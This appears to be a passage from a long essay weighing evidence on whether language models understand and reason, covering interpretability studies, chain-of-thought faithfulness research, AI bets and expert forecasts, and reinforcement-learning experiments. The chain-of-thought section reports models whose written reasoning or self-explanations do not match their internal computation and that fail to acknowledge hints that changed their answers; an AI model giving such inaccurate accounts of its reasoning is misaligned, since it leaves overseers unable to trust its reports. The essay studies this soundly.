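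When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no such procedure in their tracing, because the model had learned to add separately from learning to explain addition.

The model also used the feature for 6 + 9 outside arithmetic problems. In the journal *Polymer*, a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the feature was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. A memorized answer to "36 + 59" would not help the model predict the year in a citation, so it had learned something more general than a list of sums.

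*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, gives a more sceptical account of similar findings. They call a model's arithmetic a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. Individual neurons respond when the result falls in a certain range or has a certain pattern of digits, and each makes some answers more likely. One neuron, for instance, raises the probability of "5", "05" and "005". Enough of these rules together usually produce the sum, though none does so alone.

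This description is fair, and it helps explain why the models do poorly at long multiplication without written steps, since a rough estimate and a last digit don't determine the digits in between. It supports the critics who said models lack the general algorithm, but it counts against those who said models only look up answers they have seen.

### Streets that cannot exist

A model can also predict well with a badly wrong picture of the situation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions between places in Manhattan, then reconstructed the street map implied by the directions it generated. They did this generously, placing every intersection correctly and adding a false street only when no real one could explain a direction. The map still contained streets with physically impossible orientations. To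 test whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct directions and repeated the reconstruction, and found that such errors did not account for the incoherent map.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million sequences from simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the masses of the planet and its star, divided by the square of the distance between them. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law, which was different for each part of the data. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had learned "piecemeal heuristics".

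One reason may be that the model could predict orbits without using forces. Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and someone who has watched a planet for long enough can extend its ellipse. The last two positions alone, xₜ₋₁ and xₜ, are not enough to do this. Predicting the next position from them requires the force, because that position is roughly 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + a(Δt)², where Δt is the time between observations and the acceleration a depends on the force.

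*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that transformers that could look back over a long stretch of an orbit learned a model based on its shape, while those restricted to a short stretch learned one based on forces. The researchers also had to change the training so that the networks represented nearby positions in similar ways and kept small errors from building up. A network trained to predict the next item in a sequence can therefore learn Newton's model, but in these experiments it needed some help from the designers.

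The Othello and orbit results fit the idea that a network learns as much about a situation as its predictions require. Random Othello games have no strategy to imitate, so the network must track the board to predict which moves are legal. The idea explains the Manhattan result less well, because a correct map would help the network predict every turn. All three networks were small and trained on a single kind of data, so their successes and failures may not carry over to a large language model.

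### Spiders and ants

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations in the large language model Claude that make it more likely to say a particular word later. They found a small set that Claude can report on and can also use to reason without writing anything down.

量子位's Chinese-language news report *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」* describes experiments in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how many legs an animal that spins webs has. Claude's internal representation of "spider" became active, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from eight to six. In another test, a single replacement of "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language,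 continent and currency. This suggests that the four answers drew on one shared representation instead of four separately memorised facts.

The researchers also removed the whole set. Claude still wrote grammatically and could find a fact in a passage, but its ability to reason in several steps almost disappeared. General damage to the network would probably have harmed the easier tasks too. However, the method detects only concepts that correspond to words, so it may miss other parts of the reasoning.

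### Whether the written steps are the reasoning

In a 2026 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that people should stop treating a model's chain of thought as a record of its reasoning. If they are right, reading that text is no substitute for measurements inside the model. They accept that writing a chain of thought improves a model's answers, but deny that the steps reliably lead to the answer in a logical way. They point out that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, whatever the model wrote before it.

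Ordinary chains of thought are hard to check, so Kambhampati's group trained transformers on mazes together with the search steps of A*, a standard search program. A* keeps a list of places to try next and records each one it explores, and another program can check every entry. The models often found a correct path after writing an invalid search, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The group then trained models on search steps from other mazes, and these did as well as models trained on the correct steps, or better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and mismatched steps. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which reports the mixing experiment, concludes that consistency matters more than correctness in the search steps.

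The group got a similar result with existing language models. Training them on wrong steps followed by right answers improved their question answering more than training on right steps did. The length of the text was also misleading, since a transformer trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long searches when it was given an open space with no walls. In a separate experiment, seeing a model's steps made people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

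These experiments show that intermediate text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. But a model trained on irrelevant working has to learn to answer without relying on it, so its success is weak evidence about models trained on text that made sense. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. It compared the two kinds of model on generated school mathematics problems. Models trained on correct steps did far better than models trained on swapped or heavily shuffled steps when problems needed more steps than those in training. The meaning of the steps therefore matters when a model has to go beyond familiar problems. Even so, some correct answers followed invalid steps, and the paper warns against treating the text as a direct measurement of the reasoning.

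Researchers have also tested models' written reasoning by changing it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), they inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models and collected 45,000 responses. The hints changed the answers, but the models tended not to acknowledge them. Edits seemed to have much less effect in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), which tested models that were managing files. After a model had finished reasoning, researchers edited its statements about whether a file was locked. The edits changed the model's decision about moving the file in only one case. But one edited text listed a file as "unlocked" and still concluded "don't touch", so the model could have been following that conclusion. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) likewise found that models often recover from a change to one important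 step because other steps repeat the information.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated the chance of each final answer at successive points in a model's chain of thought. When a model answered wrongly, that answer was rarely settled at the start and usually emerged partway through the text. A chain of thought is therefore often part of the computation, rather than text written to justify a decision already made, but readers can't assume that it shows that computation completely or accurately.

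### What remains of "no understanding"

Marcus argued that language models make mistakes because they have no internal model of the world. This is wrong as a general claim about networks trained to predict sequences, because the Othello network has a model of its board and uses it. His description fits the Manhattan network much better. A correct answer doesn't show which kind of process produced it. The same language model may use a sound intermediate step for state capitals and rules of thumb for sums, so claims about understanding need to be tested one task at a time.

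Tests like this cannot settle the argument for someone who defines understanding as a link between words and the world. Replacing "spider" with "ant" shows how Claude uses its concept of a spider, but not whether that concept refers to real spiders.

A full account of how any large model works is still far off. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how the models work, towards research that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey also reported that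 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes measurements of activations more important.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable even in the largest models, and that the field misread its early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. If so, researchers could study a network directly instead of building an imperfect substitute for it, but they would still have to work out how its neurons act together to produce an answer.

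## Bets and expert forecasts with terms fixed in advance

A bet is better evidence of what someone predicted than an essay is, because the two sides have to agree beforehand on a date, a test and usually a judge. An essayist who writes that language models will never reason can decide later what would have counted as reasoning. Bets still reveal little about confidence, since someone who accepts an even-money bet may think their chance of winning is 51% or 99%.

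### Six economics exams

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet $500 against AI, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, he wrote that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and compared the enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, took the other side. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, once each, and mark them as he marks his students' work. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. If he thinks an exam or a mark is unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

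Three months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100. Only three students had done better, and an A required 60. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he admitted that relying on base rates had led him to a wrong forecast, but he did not concede the bet because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning it through luck. That is close to the chance for a model that gets an A on each exam 90% of the time, which would earn fewer than five As on six exams about 11% of the time.

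Caplan first thought that GPT-4's training data included his blog post about the exam. Friends assured him that it didn't, and he then tried a midterm from a new course. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. It can't have memorised answers to new questions, though some of them asked about Caplan's published opinions, which it could have read.

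The marks for individual questions give skeptics some support. On the first exam, GPT-4 got full marks for explaining what two other economists had written, but three out of ten for a simple problem about supply and demand. On the second exam, however, its only perfect answer was a calculation of how large a population must be before the costs of a pandemic measure exceed its benefits.

In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the first exam himself and also gave GPT-4 an A, but the margin was too narrow to make winning the bet certain. The bet remains open, and by February 2025 a prediction market put Caplan's chance of winning at 7%.

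### A llama with a bell on its tail

In June 2022, image generators often drew everything in a request but combined the parts wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander thought a slightly better language model would solve most such problems. A reader called Vitor replied that the systems lacked "an actual internal world model", that language models had the same fault, and that truly solving it seemed as hard as building a general AI.

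Alexander and Vitor bet $100 on five prompts, including a llama with a bell on its tail and a woman with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts produced a picture that was right in every detail. If they disagreed, Gwern Branwen would decide.

Alexander claimed victory after only three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge asked his staff to mark the pictures. They passed only one prompt, judging that the bell looked more like a globe and that a basketball meant to be red was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. He claimed victory again in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

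| Pictures made in | Model | Prompts passed | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best then available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 (Alexander had counted 3) | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Branwen agreed that he had won |

The terms were generous to Alexander, because with ten attempts per prompt, a model that got only 7% of its pictures right would still have about an even chance of passing each one. ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try. The prompts had been online for three years, so models may have been trained on them, but that probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since different companies' models improved steadily.

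Vitor was wrong about the date, but the pictures don't show whether the model has the internal world model he had in mind. Alexander also tried a harder prompt, for a fox in lipstick holding a red basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, and ChatGPT didn't get it quite right. Alexander compares the model's difficulty to that of a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admits he can't prove the two are alike. Vitor could reasonably reply that the model is failing in the same way as before, but on prompts with more objects.

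### A day with GPT-4

Vitor's bet prompted Marcus to propose one of his own in June 2022. Marcus expected that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and it was basically the same design with more data. He acknowledged that there might be fewer glaring errors per attempt, and that making the model fail might take three paragraphs instead of one.

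Alexander declined the bet because he and Marcus expected the same result. They were right about GPT-4, which failed at long multiplication, addition in base nine and stacking blocks with unfamiliar names. But it answered the prompts that earlier models had failed. Alexander had predicted this, and Marcus had not ruled it out.

They disagreed about what the failures meant. Marcus thought they showed that the model had no causal picture of the world, and that more data would not give it one. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He argued that a child who makes such mistakes isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have, and that a larger model might likewise improve at what it already does. One child is a very small sample, but the example does show that a mind that will later reason well can give silly answers. The dispute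 was over whether GPT-3 was developing as a child does, and the example can't settle that.

Alexander, who defended scaling, was also unsure how far it would go. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes on practical questions, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old. But he gave a 40% chance that general AI would arrive without another fundamental change in method, apart from additions such as sensors and a longer memory for text. This second forecast is compatible with a critic's view that scaling alone would probably fall short.

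### Offers that Elon Musk did not take

Marcus and Davis also offered Elon Musk a bet in 2022 that AI would still fail a set of tasks in 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, accused Musk of misleading the public about how far AI still had to go. The $500,000 was more than the original offer. Musk didn't accept, so the offer is evidence only of what the critics believed.

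The Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also lists a related question about Marcus's tasks. In early 2025, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of them before 2030.

Marcus did better with a later offer. Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus challenged him to bet on it, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk's forecast was wrong. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro still scored below the human average on SimpleBench's everyday questions.

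### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would be able to perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage is wrong, he will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he is right, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on robots.

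A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if no company has built the product. The system can be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges have not ruled on any task, so the last column below is an estimate from the evidence available in December 2026.

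| Task | Main evidence or difficulty | State |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Needs a test on films with no reviews or summaries online | Unsettled |
| Answer questions about a new novel, reading between the lines | Models handle book-length text; needs the same kind of test | Probably met |
| Write obituaries of newspaper quality without invented facts | One obvious invention spoils the piece | Unsettled |
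| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Success on ARC-AGI-3, but difficulty with a complex board game | Partly met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Software can check that cases exist, but not that a brief persuades | Probably within reach |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Length is no longer the obstacle, but "bug-free" is | Unsettled |
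| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No convincing example | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No convincing example | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Proofs of major conjectures | Arguably met |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Models write very long Lean proofs | Probably met |

OpenAI's models produced most of their October 2026 proofs from a single prompt, which fits the bet's requirement of little or no human involvement. The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether any of the proofs shifted a paradigm. The Riemann proof is a weaker case for Brundage because Alpöge guided Claude through months of work.

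Davis, who first devised the proof-conversion task, and the mathematician Daniel Litt agreed on a clarified test in which the AI must convert all 20 papers from a set covering different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results already in formal libraries, or on results that a limited amount of extra reading would connect to them. A model that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds on 99% would pass 82% of the time. The Lean proofs of 2026 show that models can do this kind of conversion, but mostly with their own proofs rather than arbitrary proofs by other people.

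The evidence on games is mixed. The best models finish ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, but those games use a small coloured grid. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it, though stronger models have come out since.

*Hurtling through 2026* offers a loose comparison for creative writing. Its forecaster wanted an AI to turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as one of his favourites. He asked two AI models, and both answered that this was clearly not yet possible. But a text adventure isn't a novel or a screenplay, and language models may be poor judges of any of these.

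If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, Brundage must win all eight of the other tasks. That helps explain why, in early 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, even though they expected AI to achieve several of his tasks. At ten-to-one stakes, the bet made sense financially for Brundage only if he thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning, and for Marcus if he thought Brundage's chance was any lower than that. Marcus asked readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

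Marcus could therefore win even if an AI matched most educated people at most mental work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who still expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, makes a similar distinction in an email that Marcus published. He defines AGI as the ability to do any cognitive task an educated person can, and says that writing like the best human poets is a higher standard.

Losing the bet might not change Marcus's mind about intelligence. He and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. In 2026, Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that even impressive performance on tasks is not sufficient evidence. The two statements are consistent, since strong evidence can fall short of proof, but the second would allow him to lose the bet and still reject the claim of generality.

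### The researchers' own dates

People who built AI systems also underestimated language models. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in summer 2022 she put the same questions to a new group of about 740. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their answers with what happened. The table shows the years by which the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of success.

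| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort lists much longer than those in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert using Google | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than such an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
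| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

ChatGPT met the first five milestones about three months after the 2022 survey closed, according to the judges who graded them. The grading is disputable because "good answers" has no exact test and ChatGPT often got facts wrong. But the researchers also gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. They expected that in 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series, although the judges agreed that a program had reached that level in 2019.

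The 2016 group forecast more accurately than the later group, even though it had to predict six years further ahead. In the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. Alexander suspects that people tend to choose a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year is. The wording of the questions also mattered a great deal. In 2016, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but every occupation only by 2138. Many of these researchers worked on other kinds of AI and may never have thought about these questions.

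The surveyed experts were sometimes too optimistic. Their median date for AI beating the best human players of Angry Birds was 2020 in the 2016 survey and 2024 in the 2022 survey, and AI still hadn't done it when Alexander wrote. In mathematics, they were too pessimistic even after a large correction. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037. OpenAI's proofs came 11 years before 2037, so the 2022 group missed by more than Steinhardt's forecasters had on competition problems.

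Litt, who helped to clarify Marcus's proof task, also bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded. Before his bet with Caplan, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had bet together on slower AI progress. They lost, and both later paid. According to an explanation quoted on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, existing trends already pointed to a loss when they chose the milestones.

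## Whether the successful systems are the ones the predictions were about

Marcus and Brundage specified in their bet how far a system may be tailored to each task. Most sceptical essays contain no such terms, so when o1 and its successors passed tests that older models had failed, people disagreed about whether the predictions had covered these newer systems. Critics said that the successes came from something added to language models. Optimists replied that the new systems were still transformers generating text one token at a time, that several had succeeded without tools, and that the critics had dismissed the whole approach, not just one stage of training.

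### Earlier and later wording

| Critic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Kambhampati's group | Language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification" (2024) | o1 is "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs" (September 2024) |
| Chollet | "pretty skeptical that we're going to see an LLM do 80%" on ARC (June 2024) | o3 is "a genuine breakthrough", but not simply a language model (December 2024) |
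| Marcus | Language models are "on their own, inherently weak" at understanding the world (2022) | Models that run code vindicate the combination of networks with symbols |
| LeCun | A machine trained on text is "never going to learn about this" (2022) | On everyday common sense, "they're just never going to get there" (2026) |

A fair way to judge these cases is by the reason each critic gave. If that reason also applies to reasoning models, the prediction does too.

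All of the critics meant more than base models. Valmeekam and colleagues describe ordinary language models as large transformers with further training on human feedback, which is already a kind of reinforcement learning. They treat o1 as an exception because they think its reinforcement learning taught it to choose useful chains of thought. They guess that it resembles AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level, with chains of thought in place of moves. OpenAI had encouraged people to see o1 as different by presenting it as a new series and resetting the version number to 1.

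Both reasons Kambhampati's group gave in its earlier work allow for this exception. One was that a model spends constant time on each word, but a footnote written before o1 existed had already excluded models that write out their reasoning. The other was that models retrieve something similar to their training text. Reasoning training rewards a correct answer whether or not it resembles that text, so it might produce something other than retrieval.

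Still, the group's claim became narrower and weaker. Someone who read in early 2024 that language models "cannot" plan would not have guessed that more training of the same kind of network might be enough. After o1, the group said only that "standard" models were "unlikely" to achieve this sort of reasoning.

Chollet's main reason for his forecast was that ordinary models stop learning once training ends and can then only retrieve stored templates. But o3 doesn't change its parameters while it works on a puzzle either, so his forecast covered it and was wrong. He quickly accepted that o3 had the ability he had said language models lacked, but he now described the system as a search over chains of thought.

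In 2022, well before hybrid systems succeeded, Marcus limited his claim to language models not "hybridized with symbolic systems", and gave Jurassic-X, from the company AI21, as an example of a hybrid. So when a model solves a problem by writing and running a program, he can count that as support for his view without changing his position.

That exception doesn't cover systems that used no tools. GPT-4 answered his old prompts in plain text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched competition planners without running any code. He also can't easily exempt models for having had reinforcement learning, because in the same 2022 reply he included InstructGPT among the systems that had not solved the problems he and Davis had raised. He described the progress as "richer parroting of larger corpora", plus some reinforcement learning to keep the systems in check.

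Computer-checked proofs are a mixed case. A proof checker is a symbolic program, and it provides certainty that the model can't provide alone. But it only accepts or rejects each step, so the model still has to find the argument. Symbolic programs also grade the model's answers during much of its training in reasoning. Marcus could fairly call that a contribution from symbolic methods, although the finished model can work without the grading program.

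LeCun has made no exception for reasoning models. His argument about accumulating errors applies to any system that writes one word after another, however it was trained, so the success of reasoning models on long problems is evidence against his argument.

### What reasoning training adds

Experiments can test whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or builds on ones the base model already has. If a base model can occasionally solve a problem, a critic who said such models couldn't solve it was wrong, even if the prediction covered only base models. If reinforcement learning creates the ability, the critic may have been right about base models. Evidence that reinforcement learning adds little therefore weakens the case for treating reasoning models as a separate kind of system.

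The best-known evidence of this sort comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared how open models did on problems with checkable answers before and after reinforcement learning. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With enough attempts, this chance is high even for a problem the model usually gets wrong. At p = 1%, for example, 256 attempts will include a correct answer about 92% of the time.

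The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem but lower its score with many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

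A model with so many attempts can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the written solutions to the grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of these 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The base model could solve nearly all of these problems but rarely did. This is strong evidence against the claim that it cannot reason, though it is little help to a user who doesn't know which of 256 answers is right.

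Yue and colleagues also found that training a small model on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model helped it solve more problems, even when many attempts were allowed. This method, called distillation, trains the small model to predict the stronger model's text. Next-word training can therefore add reasoning ability if the text contains good enough reasoning, although in this case a model trained with reinforcement learning had to write that text first.

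*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about short training. After reinforcement learning, a small model solved 29 school mathematics problems it had previously failed. The original model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the improvement from short training came from better formatting, but longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning.

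### Abilities that were not there before

Standard reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model to solve problems it always fails, because there are no correct attempts to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as a reason Yue's trained models stayed within the limits of their base models, and argues that training on problems in a suitable order can overcome this difficulty.

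Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial credit to overcome the same difficulty. They adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions, so the model could not have seen either during training. Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-trained model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. These 12,800 failures imply an average success rate below roughly 1 in 4,000.

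Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it never produced one. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, then only for complete solutions. After the switch, it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more training steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model a method it had almost never used before. But the researchers had to design the partial credit, and the new skill had limits. In related experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of skills, but poorly on problems that needed an unconventional solution.

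*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for Yue's result. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is already close to 100%. More training on that problem can't raise the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems. In the paper's experiment, extending training from five to 20 passes through the problems raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

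They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more became unsolvable. The gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Some of these problems may therefore have been very hard for the base model, not impossible. Chen and colleagues have better evidence from a second experiment, in which they trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

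Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 reasoning features that emerged only during reinforcement learning, and others that the base model already had and the training strengthened. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The findings are compatible because the studies looked for different things.

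Reinforcement learning can draw out ability a base model already has or add new ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the limits on what it adds depend on the base model, the task and the length of training. The base models tested already had much of the ability needed for ordinary school and competition problems, but almost none of the ability needed for the robot puzzles.

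### More computation or better methods

Those experiments used small open models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that help separate the stages of training in much larger ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the prediction error that next-word training reduces and later reinforcement learning doesn't affect. The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

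| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had almost equally good next-word training, so their 22-point difference must come mostly from what OpenAI did afterwards. This supports the critics who attributed the gains to something added to the language model. It also fits Valmeekam's guess that o1 was a modified GPT-4o. If so, "fundamentally different in nature" describes o1's training better than its underlying network.

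GPT-4.5 is the best evidence in the table for scaling. It was a larger model without o1's reasoning training, and it scored ten points above GPT-4o, a clear improvement but a smaller one than o1's.

thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. That doesn't mean scaling had stopped working. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, in which case those years hardly tested the scaling claim at all.

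Since then, next-word training has improved much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Additions to next-word training therefore can't explain all the successes of late 2026. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing other methods as "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that he understates what later training can do.

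However, next-word training can improve without scaling. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan still thinks computation may be the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning.

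Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given level of capability takes about six times less computation each year. If that rate held for four years, the same level would take about 1,300 times less. A critic who said that more computation without new methods would not be enough can therefore argue that nobody has tested that claim cleanly at the frontier. But this defence doesn't help with predictions that scaling has already refuted, such as the one about the size of model needed for school word problems. It also doesn't vindicate Marcus's call for a different approach, since most of these improvements were better ways to train the same kind of network.

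### From "cannot" to "not reliably"

Many critics once said that models lacked certain abilities altogether, and critics now often say that models are unreliable. Marcus made both complaints from the start, though optimists sometimes call the change a retreat. In his 2020 essay for The Gradient, he wrote that GPT-2's answers "vary wildly" between trials and that systems like it don't represent thoughts "in a reliable enough way to be useful". That August, he and Davis wrote that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world". In 2022, Marcus said he would be very surprised if GPT-4 did not have the same "fundamental lack of reliability".

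In the same 2020 essay, Marcus also made the stronger claim that GPT-2 had "no idea what it is talking about" and that the systems of the time could repeat knowledge but couldn't really understand a developing story. A critic who now mentions only reliability has kept the weaker of the two claims. Reliability isn't a new standard, but citing it doesn't make the stronger claim right.

Kambhampati's group added a new standard after o1 did well on PlanBench, arguing that tests should also consider cost, time and guarantees of correctness. Valmeekam and colleagues explain that PlanBench originally ignored efficiency because an ordinary model's running time depended only on the length of its answer. The change was reasonable, because a reasoning model can use much more computation on one problem than on another, but a high cost is not evidence that a model can't plan.

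Reliability is also harder to test than ability. One correct answer can refute the claim that a model cannot do a task, but testing whether it does the task reliably requires a stated error rate and a fair sample of questions. Marcus offered to find many GPT-4 failures within a day but specified neither, and a persistent tester can find failures even in a very reliable model.

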